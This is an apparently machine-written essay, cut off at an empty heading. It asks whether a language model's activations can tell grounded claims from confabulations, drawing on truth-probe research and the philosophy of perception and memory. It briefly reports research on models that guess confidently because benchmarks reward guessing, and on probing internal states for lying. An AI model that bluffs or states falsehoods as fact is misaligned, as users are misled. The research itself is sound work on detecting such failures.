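# Can a Language Model's Internals Distinguish Grounded Claims from Confabulations?

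## Grounded claims, confabulations and the internal states of a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them for facts. Some answers draw on something the model learned, but it makes up others in the same fluent prose, with no warning to the reader. Engineers have looked for a difference between the two in the numbers the model computes as it writes. It is less clear whether the difference is there at all. This question resembles a dispute in philosophy about whether a person who sees something and a person who hallucinates it are in the same mental state.

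Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a language model will normally supply "Honolulu". Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has learned nothing about any Brenda Johnston may supply "Portland". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses both prompts as illustrations. The completions look alike because each names a city without hedging. Anyone with access to birth records could tell which answer to trust, but the question is what could tell them apart without the records.

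### From a prompt to the next word

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a language model turns a prompt into an answer. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. At this point "it" has the same numbers in every sentence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at one token with information from others, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention updates the numbers for "it" to reflect "class". After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks the most likely token or draws one at random, favouring likely ones. It then adds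 that token to the text and runs the computation again.

The numbers that arise along the way are the model's activations, or its internal state. Two things fix them: the weights, which training sets and which stay put while the model answers, and the text so far, including any tokens the model has already produced. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model gives the answer the probability

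$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model computes each factor in one pass through its layers, and nothing outside that pass affects the result. If a registrar corrected Brenda Johnston's birth certificate, the model's activations would not change.

Researchers have a fair idea of what the layers do for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues, building on earlier work by Geva and others, describe how early layers add attributes of Barack Obama to the tokens of his name, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the attribute the sentence needs. The early layers have little to add for Brenda Johnston, but the last step must still produce probabilities that sum to one, and after "born in the city of" most of that probability goes to cities. A chatbot can also reply that it doesn't know.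 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing never scores worse than not answering.

A detector that works from internal states alone may use the model's activations, including its attention weights, or the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. It may also use repeated samples, for example by checking whether ten answers to the same question agree. It may not search the web, query a database or go back to the training corpus. Repeated samples are allowed because they are drawn from probabilities already fixed by the model's weights and the prompt, so they add nothing new except random variation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares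 46 methods of these sorts and divides them into "white-box" methods, which need access to the model's inner workings, and "black-box" methods, which need only its text. Building many of these detectors requires examples that someone has already marked right or wrong, but the finished detectors judge new answers without outside help.

### What a claim can be grounded in

A claim is grounded when the model makes it because of a suitable source. That source may be a text in the prompt, the training data or, through either of these, the fact itself, and a claim can be grounded in one of them but not another. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for made-up answers, gives the example of a user who supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model replies Paris, which is true but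 not grounded in the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a more realistic example, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model writes 1998.

An answer can also be consistent with the training data and still be false. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was out of date. They classify the error as a failure of factuality, meaning correctness about the world, and reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data.

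These grounds differ in how directly they affect the internal state. A text in the prompt affects the activations directly, because the model is processing its tokens. The training data are no longer present when the model answers a question, and affect it only through the weights, which hold no reliable record of which document had which effect. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, borrow the term "source amnesia" from psychology for the resulting behaviour. They had the model LLaMA-2 describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and when they then asked for a citation, it supplied and summarised a paper that does not exist. The fact itself has the least direct effect, since it reached the model, if at all, through what people wrote about it.

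Checking a claim against the training data is hard even for researchers, who often lack the corpus. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have it in their training data. They check for consistency, which is weaker than grounding. Suppose the corpus contained an obituary of a Brenda Johnston born in Portland, but that page had left no usable trace in the weights. "Portland" would then agree with the training data and still be a guess. Agreement alone cannot establish the causal link that the word "because" in the definition requires.

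### Four kinds of answer

Being grounded and being true are separate matters. With the training data as the ground, an answer can fall into any of four cases.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Recalled truth: Barack Obama was born in Honolulu. | Learned falsehood: humans use only 10% of their brain. |
| **Ungrounded** | Lucky guess: a birthday picked more or less at random that happens to be right. | False confabulation: Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, is known for its novels. |

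Models learn falsehoods because their training data contains many of them. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical paper on why models make things up, cites research on large text collections in which the 10% myth appeared substantially more often than the correct statement. A model that repeats the myth may be drawing on its training data just as it does when it completes the Obama sentence, even though the data is wrong in this case.

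Lucky guesses attract less attention because they look like knowledge on a test. Many epistemologists deny that they are knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies philosophical definitions to language models, gives Robert Nozick's reason, which is that a guess has no justification. How often a guess is right depends on how many answers are plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates. All were wrong, which is unsurprising when only one of 365 possible dates is right.

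In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to decide from a small table whether exactly one candidate qualified. One decisive entry was missing, but the model could use a tool to fetch it. In 21 of 64 cases, the model committed to a candidate without fetching the entry. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong. Bronder gave every prompt two hidden completions, one that made the answer right and one that made it wrong, so the near-even split reflects the design and doesn't show how often models' unsupported answers are right in general. Grading only for correctness would have grouped the eleven right answers with the well-supported ones.

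Some errors are hard to classify using the table. Cheang and colleagues point out that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names occur together so often in the training data. The model can make this error even if no text stated that he was born there, so the claim lacks a suitable source and counts as a confabulation, although the training data influence it much more than they influence "Portland".

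### Hallucination or confabulation

These failures are usually called hallucinations, but people use the word for different things. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative definition, output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. The 10% myth is a hallucination only under the first definition, and a lucky correct birthday guess only under the second. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and most reported a single rate that combined different failures.

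Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for the false memories that some patients with dementia or brain injury produce without intending to deceive. Šekrst (2024), in *Chinese Chat Room*, also worries that "hallucination" implies perception. *Language Without Propositions* adds that the metaphor suggests a model that knows the truth but misperceives it, which comes close to assuming an answer to this report's question about internal states. *Confabulation* (2024) reports another reason to avoid the word, tact towards people with mental illness, but concedes that much of the technical literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

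"Confabulation" is also a metaphor. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that patients and models behave alike in filling gaps, but that the mechanisms are quite different. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", and ask what would be lost by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot errors. They may be right about the metaphors, but the distinction in the table doesn't depend on the term used, and we still need a name for a claim that a model produces without a suitable source and states as fact. "Confabulation" is adequate if it includes such claims when they happen to be true.

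Technical papers often define confabulation more narrowly, and their definitions differ, even between two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib gives the right protein variant on one try and a wrong one on another. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation only if no rewording, instruction or sampling setting that they try brings out the right answer, and the model never expresses doubt along the way. They would call the sotorasib error a semantic illusion instead, because the model gives the right answer on another try.

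### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors don't use these definitions. Their builders compare each answer with a reference answer, mark it correct or incorrect, and look for signals that predict the mark. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a label such as true or false.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen non-error. Suppose a probe gives two false answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true answer, the exception being 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as half. Random scores give an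 AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms where errors are rare. Agnimo and colleagues report a second measure alongside it for unbalanced data.

Marking answers as correct or incorrect groups recalled truths with lucky guesses, and learned falsehoods with false confabulations. In a set of 100 answers, 60 might be recalled truths, 5 lucky guesses, 10 learned falsehoods and 25 false confabulations. A perfect detector of grounding would flag the 5 lucky guesses but not the 10 learned falsehoods, so its AUROC would be about 0.82 when scored on correctness. A mediocre detector of falsehood could get the same AUROC, so the score alone would not show which kind of detector had produced it.

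The mixture of errors labelled "incorrect" also varies from one test to the next. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), whose own detector learns to predict correctness, sorted errors by apparent cause. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, they attributed 47.6% of errors to wrong knowledge, where the model settles firmly on an incorrect association, and 37.4% to missing knowledge. On ScientistQA, which asks about scientists' careers, they attributed 5.4% to wrong knowledge and about 43% to missing knowledge. These categories do not correspond exactly to those in the table, since "wrong knowledge" could include both Obama's birth in Chicago and the 10% myth, and Tong and colleagues warn that their sorting rules differ between benchmarks. Even so, nearly half the "incorrect" examples for a probe trained on TriviaQA would come from wrong knowledge, compared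 with very few for one trained on ScientistQA.

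## The common-factor and disjunctivist accounts, and what each implies for a detector

Researchers label an answer correct or incorrect by checking it against the world, but a detector has to predict that label from the model's internals. Philosophers of perception have argued for decades about a similar gap between inner states and the world. Suppose one person sees a lemon, another hallucinates one, and their brain activity is exactly the same. On the common-factor view, they share a basic mental state, and seeing is that state plus a suitable relation to a lemon. Disjunctivists deny this and hold that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of state, even when the person can't tell which one they are in.

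The comparison with language models is only an analogy. It requires only that a grounded claim and a confabulation could share an internal state while just one of them has a source, so models don't need to have experiences for it to hold.

### The argument from hallucination

Naïve realists believe that when someone sees a lemon, the lemon is part of the experience as well as a cause of it. The argument from hallucination tries to refute them:

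1. A person can have a hallucination of a lemon that they cannot tell, by reflecting on it, from seeing one.
2. No lemon is part of the hallucination, because no lemon is there.
3. If a person cannot tell two experiences apart by reflection, the experiences are of the same basic kind.
4. So seeing a lemon is an experience of a kind that can occur without any lemon, and the lemon is no part of what makes it that kind of experience.

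Disjunctivists accept premises 1 and 2 but reject premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) credits the philosopher J.M. Hinton with first setting out this position clearly. Hinton thought that failing to notice a difference between two experiences doesn't amount to noticing something they share, since the failure may only show the limits of reflection.

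Howard Robinson's causal version of the argument doesn't need premise 3. A neuroscientist could, in principle, produce a hallucination of a lemon by stimulating someone's brain into the same activity that seeing one involves. Robinson adds the principle that the same immediate cause has the same immediate effect, so the two experiences are of the same kind. Disjunctivists reject this principle as applied to experience. They say the brain activity amounts to seeing only if the lemon is there too, because the lemon is a constituent of seeing.

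A perfect forgery could match a genuine banknote atom for atom and still be a forgery, because it did not come from the mint. Disjunctivists think that two experiences can likewise match in every internal detail and differ in kind. Common-factor theorists think that two experiences that match internally must be of the same kind, just as two physically identical sheets are the same kind of paper.

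Scott Sturgeon argues that the common-factor view should be the default because it explains so much. Someone who seems to see a rock flying at their head will duck, and reasonably so, whether or not there is a rock. Either experience also teaches them what it is like to see a rock coming. A disjunctivist can reply that people who can't tell a hallucination from seeing will naturally act as if they were seeing. This reply explains the ducking, but it explains less convincingly how someone could learn what seeing is like from an experience that, according to some disjunctivists, lacks the conscious character of seeing.

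### Kinds of state and kinds of reason

The name "disjunctivism" comes from Hinton's treatment of cautious reports such as "I seem to see a flash of light". He took this report to be equivalent to a disjunction, or "either–or" statement: either I see a flash of light, or I am having an illusion of one. The disjunction leaves open which of these happened, so it doesn't name an event that happens in both cases. Hinton challenged his opponents to show that the cautious report means anything more than the disjunction.

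Paul Snowdon, a later disjunctivist, found a gap in Hinton's argument. Describing something with a disjunction doesn't show that the cases have no kind in common. For example, "X wrote down a number that is either 2 or an odd prime" is equivalent to "X wrote down a prime number", which names a single kind. Snowdon credited Hinton with the weaker result that talking about how things seem doesn't commit people to a common element in seeing and hallucinating.

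Snowdon used the weaker result against an argument by Paul Grice. In the example, a person stands in front of a real clock while a neuroscientist makes them hallucinate a clock. The experience matches the scene, but the person does not see the clock. Grice concluded that our concept of seeing requires the object to cause the experience. Snowdon argued that this is persuasive only if seeing and hallucinating involve the same sort of experience, which then needs a cause added to count as seeing. On either view, the hallucinated clock corresponds to the lucky guess, because the experience matches the world without the right connection to it.

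John McDowell came to disjunctivism through a worry about knowledge. He holds that when it appears to someone that there is a lemon, either this is a mere appearance or the fact that there is a lemon is manifest to them. A manifest fact is within their point of view, so it can give them a better reason to believe in the lemon than a hallucination could. He therefore rejects the inference that, because a person can't tell a perfect hallucination from seeing, the difference must lie outside their point of view, where it couldn't improve their reasons for belief.

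McDowell has to give up the idea that people have infallible access to their own minds, since a person may know that there appears to be a lemon without knowing which sort of appearance it is. Crispin Wright objects that McDowell's account does not answer the sceptic, who can grant that people sometimes see lemons and still ask what entitles anyone to think that this is one of those times. McDowell admits that he has no proof against deception, and claims only to have removed one support for the sceptic's argument.

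M.G.F. Martin's disjunctivism is about what experiences are. Martin is a naïve realist who holds that each mental event has a fundamental kind, the most specific account of what it essentially is. Seeing a lemon and hallucinating one may both be experiences as of a lemon, but that is not the fundamental kind of the seeing. Part of Martin's case rests on modesty about what reflection can reveal. For something to count as an experience as of a lemon, Martin requires only that reflection could not distinguish it from seeing one. Opponents who require something more must suppose that reflection could reveal whenever it is missing, which Martin thinks credits people with too much insight into their own minds.

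McDowell's claim about reasons and Martin's claim about kinds are largely independent. Duncan Pritchard, the best-known recent defender of disjunctivism about reasons, says that in good cases a person's reason for believing that the lemon is there is that they see that it is there. They could not have this reason if there were no lemon, and they can know by reflection that they have it. Snowdon, Alex Byrne and Heather Logue point out that someone can accept a view like this and still believe that seeing and hallucinating share some mental state, as Alan Millar explicitly does.

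### Screening off

Martin's version faces a problem that McDowell's can largely avoid. A modified causal argument grants that seeing has conditions outside the brain, and relies on the thought that hallucinating has none:

1. A certain pattern of brain activity is enough, on its own, to produce a hallucinatory experience of kind H.
2. The same brain activity occurs when someone sees a lemon.
3. So an experience of kind H also occurs when someone sees a lemon.
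4. In the hallucination, H explains why the person believes there is a lemon and reaches for it.
5. H is also present when the person really sees a lemon, so it should explain the belief and the reaching there too. Nothing is left for the lemon's presence in the experience to explain.

This is called "screening off". One factor screens off another from an outcome if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't change what we should expect.

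Martin accepts that the two cases have something in common but denies that it is a positive kind of experience. When a hallucination has the same immediate causes as seeing, all we can say about its conscious character is that reflection could not distinguish it from seeing. This property explains the reaching only because seeing a lemon leads people to reach out, and people who can't tell their situation from seeing one do the same. Martin therefore argues that the shared property can't make seeing redundant as an explanation.

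Many philosophers find this too thin an account of hallucination. *Indiscriminability and the Phenomenal* (Siegel 2004) considers creatures, perhaps dogs, that have experiences but make no judgements about them. On one reading, two experiences are indiscriminable if the subject cannot know that they differ. A dog that makes no judgements can never know this, so all its experiences are indiscriminable and, by Martin's standard, the same. Hallucinating a tomato would be the same experience for the dog as hallucinating a bone. On another reading, two experiences are indiscriminable only if the subject is disposed to judge them identical, so no two of the dog's experiences are indiscriminable.

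Martin replies that the relevant notion is impersonal, meaning that people can work out which of the dog's experiences reflection would distinguish, even if the dog can't reflect. Siegel answers that nobody can reflect on a dog's experiences from the inside, and that an outsider would have to investigate them empirically. In a later paper, *The Epistemic Conception of Hallucination*, Siegel adds that introspection gives people more knowledge of their hallucinations than Martin's account can explain.

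Siegel's objection seems right, and it carries over to language models. If we defined a confabulation as a claim that the model can't distinguish from recall, then every claim from a model that can't judge its own states would count as one. Whether models can judge their own states is a separate, experimental question. A probe is closer to the outsider's empirical investigation, because it measures the model's states whether or not the model can report on them. Two answers that read alike, and that the model can't tell apart, may still have activations that a probe can separate.

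Other disjunctivists need not follow Martin. Moran disputes step 3, arguing that a hallucinatory experience has causal requirements that perception never meets. If so, H does not occur when someone sees a lemon, and a naïve realist can adopt whatever theory of hallucination is otherwise best. Benj Hellie, in *The "screening-off" argument for epistemic disjunctivism*, thinks Martin was wrong to see only one solution. Hellie says Martin assumes that if one internal property sometimes realises a mental property involving the world, no other internal property ever does. Without that assumption, a naïve realist can give positive accounts of hallucinations, and different accounts for different hallucinations.

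### Remembering and confabulating

Vision is a good comparison for a model that answers from a document in its prompt, because the document is present and affects the model as it answers. A model that answers from its weights is more like a person remembering, because its source is no longer present. The philosophy of memory also has a developed account of confabulation.

The standard theory of remembering comes from a 1966 paper by C.B. Martin and Max Deutscher. In *Beyond the causal theory?*, Michaelian and Robins summarise it as the view that remembering an event requires a causal connection, sustained by a memory trace, between the original experience and the later representation. The person need not realise that they are remembering. In Martin and Deutscher's best-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), a painter paints a scene he believes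 is imaginary, but it exactly matches one he saw as a child.

The trace matters because a past experience can cause a present belief by a route outside the person. Someone who has completely forgotten an event may read about it in their own diary. Their experience caused the diary entry, which caused their present belief, but they have relearned the event rather than remembered it. Some philosophers have hoped to do without traces by saying that a person who remembers has simply kept an ability. Hoerl doubts this works, because something other than the diary has to ground the ability, and it is hard to see what that could be except a trace.

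Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, uses the causal theory to define confabulation. Bernecker argues that a confabulation can be true, and so objects to the usual clinical definition of it as false memory. For example, a hypochondriac may seem to remember having had thyroid cancer, on little or no evidence, and may really have had it without any doctor detecting it. A patient with no access to the facts of their own life may happen to give their correct age.

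William Hirstein prefers to define confabulations as ill-grounded claims, meaning claims without proper justification. Bernecker replies that memories can lack justification too. In his example, Jill learns that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, and her friends later show her plausible evidence for 1964 as a joke. She is no longer justified in believing the original date, but if she goes on believing it, she still remembers it. Confabulations can also be justified on some theories, such as those that define justification as fit with one's other beliefs, because many confabulations fit very well. Bernecker concludes that the defining feature of confabulations is that they lack the right causal history, not that they are false or poorly justified.

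Bernecker describes the right history with a counterfactual, that the person would not represent the thing now if they had not represented it in the past. The example of Jane, who is depressed, shows why a causal link alone is not enough. Her memory turns every friendly meeting into an unfriendly one. She meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later seems to remember that Jennifer disliked her. Her belief is true and her experience helped to cause it, but she doesn't remember Jennifer's dislike, because she would have believed the same thing if Jennifer had been friendly.

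The same test helps clarify the case of Brenda Johnston. Even if her obituary had some small effect on the weights, "Portland" is still a confabulation if the model would have given that answer for any unfamiliar name of that sort. The answer "Honolulu" for Barack Obama passes the test only if the counterfactual covers all the texts that give his birthplace, because there are so many that removing any one of them would change nothing. If they had all given another city, the model would have given it too. Checking this directly would require retraining the model on altered data, which a detector confined to internal states cannot do.

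On the causal theory, Bernecker says, a person who gets a cue counts as remembering only if they still need the trace to produce the answer. Otherwise they are only repeating the cue. Similarly, a model that copies a birthplace from its prompt can be grounded in the prompt without recalling anything from training.

Simulationists reject the causal requirement. Kourken Michaelian, their leading defender, describes remembering as constructing a picture of a past event, using the same abilities that people use to imagine future ones. The picture may contain nothing retained from the original experience. Someone remembers when the memory system is functioning reliably, meaning that it tends to produce accurate pictures, and confabulates when it is functioning unreliably. Michaelian calls a confabulation that happens to be accurate a veridical confabulation. Bernecker objects that reliability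 itself needs an explanation, because if no causal process connects present pictures with past events, it is a mystery why they agree so often.

Michaelian and Bernecker both allow that a confabulation can happen to be true. Bernecker would look for the fault in the history of the individual claim, while Michaelian would look for it in how the system was working when it produced the claim. Michaelian's approach seems more promising for a detector, at least if the model's activations differ when it is working unreliably. For instance, a model has a good record on well-known people and a poor one on obscure people, and its activations might indicate which kind of person a claim is about.

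Sarah Robins separates misremembering from confabulating, two failures that are often both called "confabulation". Both involve an inaccurate representation of an event, but only a person who misremembers has retained information from it. Remembering involves both retained information and an accurate representation. Robins's scheme has no place for confabulations that are true by luck, so it doesn't fit this report's definition, but it does fit the difference between two errors discussed earlier. When a model outputs that Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a real association from its training data, which resembles misremembering. When it places Brenda Johnston in Portland, it has retained nothing about her, which is closer to Robins's confabulating.

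Relational accounts of memory are the nearest thing to disjunctivism about the past. Dorothea Debus, for example, holds that when someone recollects an event, the event itself is part of the experience. Imagining a similar event would then be a different kind of experience, however similar it seemed. But it isn't clear how an event that no longer exists could be part of a present experience. The causal theory doesn't face this problem, since causes are often over by the time their effects occur. That also makes it easier to apply to language models.

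All these theories are about what remembering is, not how people tell that they are remembering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory addresses this difference by distinguishing third-person from first-person memory markers. A causal link to the original experience is a third-person marker. It may settle whether someone remembers, but the person can't inspect it. Vividness and detail are first-person markers. Psychologists who study "source monitoring" find that memories of real experiences tend to be more detailed than memories of imagined ones, and to include less information about the mental effort that produced them. People rely on such signs, which are useful but sometimes mislead. Most of what a detector could find in a model's activations would be evidence of the same kind, signs that usually accompany having a source.

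### Knowledge as a mental state

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) offers a position between the two camps. Williamson treats knowing as a mental state in its own right, which a person can be in only if what they know is true. Philosophers have usually treated it as belief that meets further conditions, such as truth and justification. On Williamson's account, seeing that there is a lemon on the table is a way of knowing it, and no one can be in that state while hallucinating the lemon. He denies that the state divides into an experience plus outside conditions.

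Williamson agrees with McDowell up to this point, but sees no need for a disjunctive account of appearances, because when it appears to someone that there is a lemon, that appearance can be one ordinary mental state common to seeing and hallucinating. Someone who wants to protect the special status of the good case therefore only needs to deny that the good case is this common state plus something extra. This removes much of the motive for Martin's thin account of hallucination.

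Williamson also answers the worry that knowledge, because it depends partly on facts outside the head, explains nothing that internal states don't already explain. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house for a diamond, at growing risk of being caught. If the burglar had merely believed that there was a diamond inside, and the belief was true by luck, some discovery during the night might well have ended the search. The long search is more likely if the burglar knew about the diamond. Knowledge is better at explaining behaviour over a period in which evidence can turn up than at explaining a single movement.

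Researchers who try to define knowledge for language models tend to look for something inside the model. *Defining Knowledge* works out what five philosophical definitions, including Williamson's, would require of a model, and finds that computer scientists often use the word "knowledge" without settling on a definition. It also reports a survey of 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred and whether language models can know things. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, which requires, roughly, that a single internal state be the common cause of a family of related answers. Researchers can look for such a state in the weights and activations, but the condition does not concern the source of the information, so a thoroughly learned myth could apparently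 meet it as well as a fact.

### What success or failure would mean

Neither philosophical account predicts whether a detector will work. Disjunctivists usually allow that the brain could be in the same state during seeing and hallucinating, and common-factor theorists allow that the two have different earlier causes. When the brain states match, both accounts place the difference between seeing and hallucinating at least partly outside the head. Engineers who look for grounding in a model's activations assume that having a source usually leaves a recognisable mark on the model's internal state. Neither account provides that assumption, so it has to be tested empirically.

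The philosophers' dispute applies most directly when no such mark exists. Suppose two training runs ended with identical weights, but one model learned Brenda Johnston's birthplace from an accurate record and the other arrived at "Portland" by accident. This will not happen in practice, but it shows where the views differ. Given the same prompt, the two models have the same activations, so a detector that reads only activations must treat their answers alike. By Bernecker's standard, the first model recalls the birthplace and the second confabulates it. By Michaelian's standard, both answers would be classified the same way if the two systems were equally reliable. A common-factor theorist would say the models are in the same state with different histories, while a disjunctivist about kinds would say they are in two different states.

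Screening off is exact here. Once the activations are known, the source adds nothing to a prediction of the next token:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{activations}, \text{source}) = p(\text{next token} \mid \text{activations}).$$

The common-factor theorist therefore has the stronger argument about a single word of output. The source matters more to other questions, such as why a model's answers about thousands of people's birthplaces mostly agree with the records, or whether it would have answered differently if the records had been different. A full description of the activations behind one answer doesn't answer these questions. Williamson makes the same kind of point about the burglar, though a common-factor theorist can accept it and say that the history provides the explanation without being part of the state.

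The table sets out how each account would interpret the possible results.

| Result | Common-factor account | Disjunctivism about kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The detector separates grounded claims from confabulations. | The claims did not share their whole internal state. Having a source made an internal difference, and the detector found it. | The claims differ in kind because of their sources. The detector found a sign of this, which is not what the difference consists in. |
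| It fails, although the activations differ. | The method may have missed a sign of grounding, or the activations may differ for unrelated reasons. | The same. |
| It fails because the activations match. | The claims share one state and differ only in their histories. The detector has missed nothing about the state. | The claims are different states. The activations are the part that they have in common. |
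| It works on one set of questions and fails on another. | It relied on something that accompanies grounding only in the first set. | The same. |

In every row, an engineer would take the same next step under either account. They would check the source if the activations match, and improve the detector or use a wider range of test questions if the activations differ. The accounts disagree about whether a detector that fails on matching activations has read all of the model's state or only part of it.

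If McDowell's disjunctivism about reasons applies to language models, a grounded claim could have better support than a confabulation even if no detector could tell them apart and nothing inside the model revealed the difference. Applying it requires caution, because a model may not have reasons in the sense that people do. Wright's objection would also apply, because a user who sees the answer "Portland" and can't tell which sort of answer it is gets little help from learning that one sort is well supported.

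## The view that internal states separate true claims from false ones

A detector can work only if activations usually differ between good and bad answers. Many researchers believe that they do, and that a simple classifier can use them to tell whether a claim is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give a reason to expect this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write next, which depends partly on whether the last sentence was true. A writer is fairly likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception, but more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by going on to the other planets. A model will predict both texts better if its internal state reflects whether the sentence was true.

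If a model's internal states do separate true claims from false ones, we need another explanation for why it produces falsehoods. Azaria and Mitchell's main explanation is that a model commits to one token at a time. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet. This kind of falsehood might show in the activations only after the model has written it.

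### Building a probe

Training a probe requires statements labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 of them on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then swapped in the value from another row to make the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

The researcher then runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer and one token. Azaria and Mitchell used the last token and tried five layers, from the middle to the end, in two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. They reasoned that early layers process low-level features of the text and that the last layer mostly serves to choose the next token. Layer 20 worked best in OPT and layer 16 in LLaMA2. Each layer produces 4,096 activations per token.

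Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an experiment to choose where to record the model's activations. They had LLaMA-2-13B label the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They then reran it many times, each time replacing the activations at one token and layer with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Some of the replacements that pushed the model towards TRUE were at the statement's last word and full stop, in the earlier and middle layers. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model gathers information about the whole statement there, and recorded activations at the full stop in layer 15.

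The last step is to fit a classifier. Logistic regression, the usual choice, gives each of the $d$ numbers in an activation $h$ a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average error over the $n$ labelled statements, where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

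$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right].$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. A difference-of-means probe gets its direction without any fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

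$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h).$$

Marks and Tegmark first shift all the activations so that their overall average is zero, which removes the need for a constant.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and four statements produced these activations:

| Statement | Activation $h$ | Score with $\theta = (2, 0)$ | Score with $w = (1, -1)$ |
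|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in France (false) | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so $\theta$ is (2, 0). This is exactly the effect of truth here, because correcting the country always adds 2 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. But $\theta$ classifies only two of the four statements correctly, because changing the city from Tokyo to Paris adds 4 to both numbers, which outweighs the effect of truth. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the effect of the city and classifies all four correctly. With $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the true statements get a probability of about 0.73 and the false ones about 0.27. Further fitting lengthens $w$ and moves these probabilities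 towards 1 and 0.

But truth contributes (2, 0), not (1, −1). Suppose we want the rest of the model to treat "Paris is in Japan" as true. Adding (2, 0) to its activation gives (3, 2), the activation of "Paris is in France". Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which the logistic probe classifies as true but which matches none of the true statements. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the difference of means, $\theta$, as the truth direction. When they test on data like the training data, they correct for features such as the city by scoring each activation $h$ with $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the true and false groups. If the four points had a little random scatter, this correction would turn $\theta$ almost all the way to (1, −1).

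### The search for a truth direction

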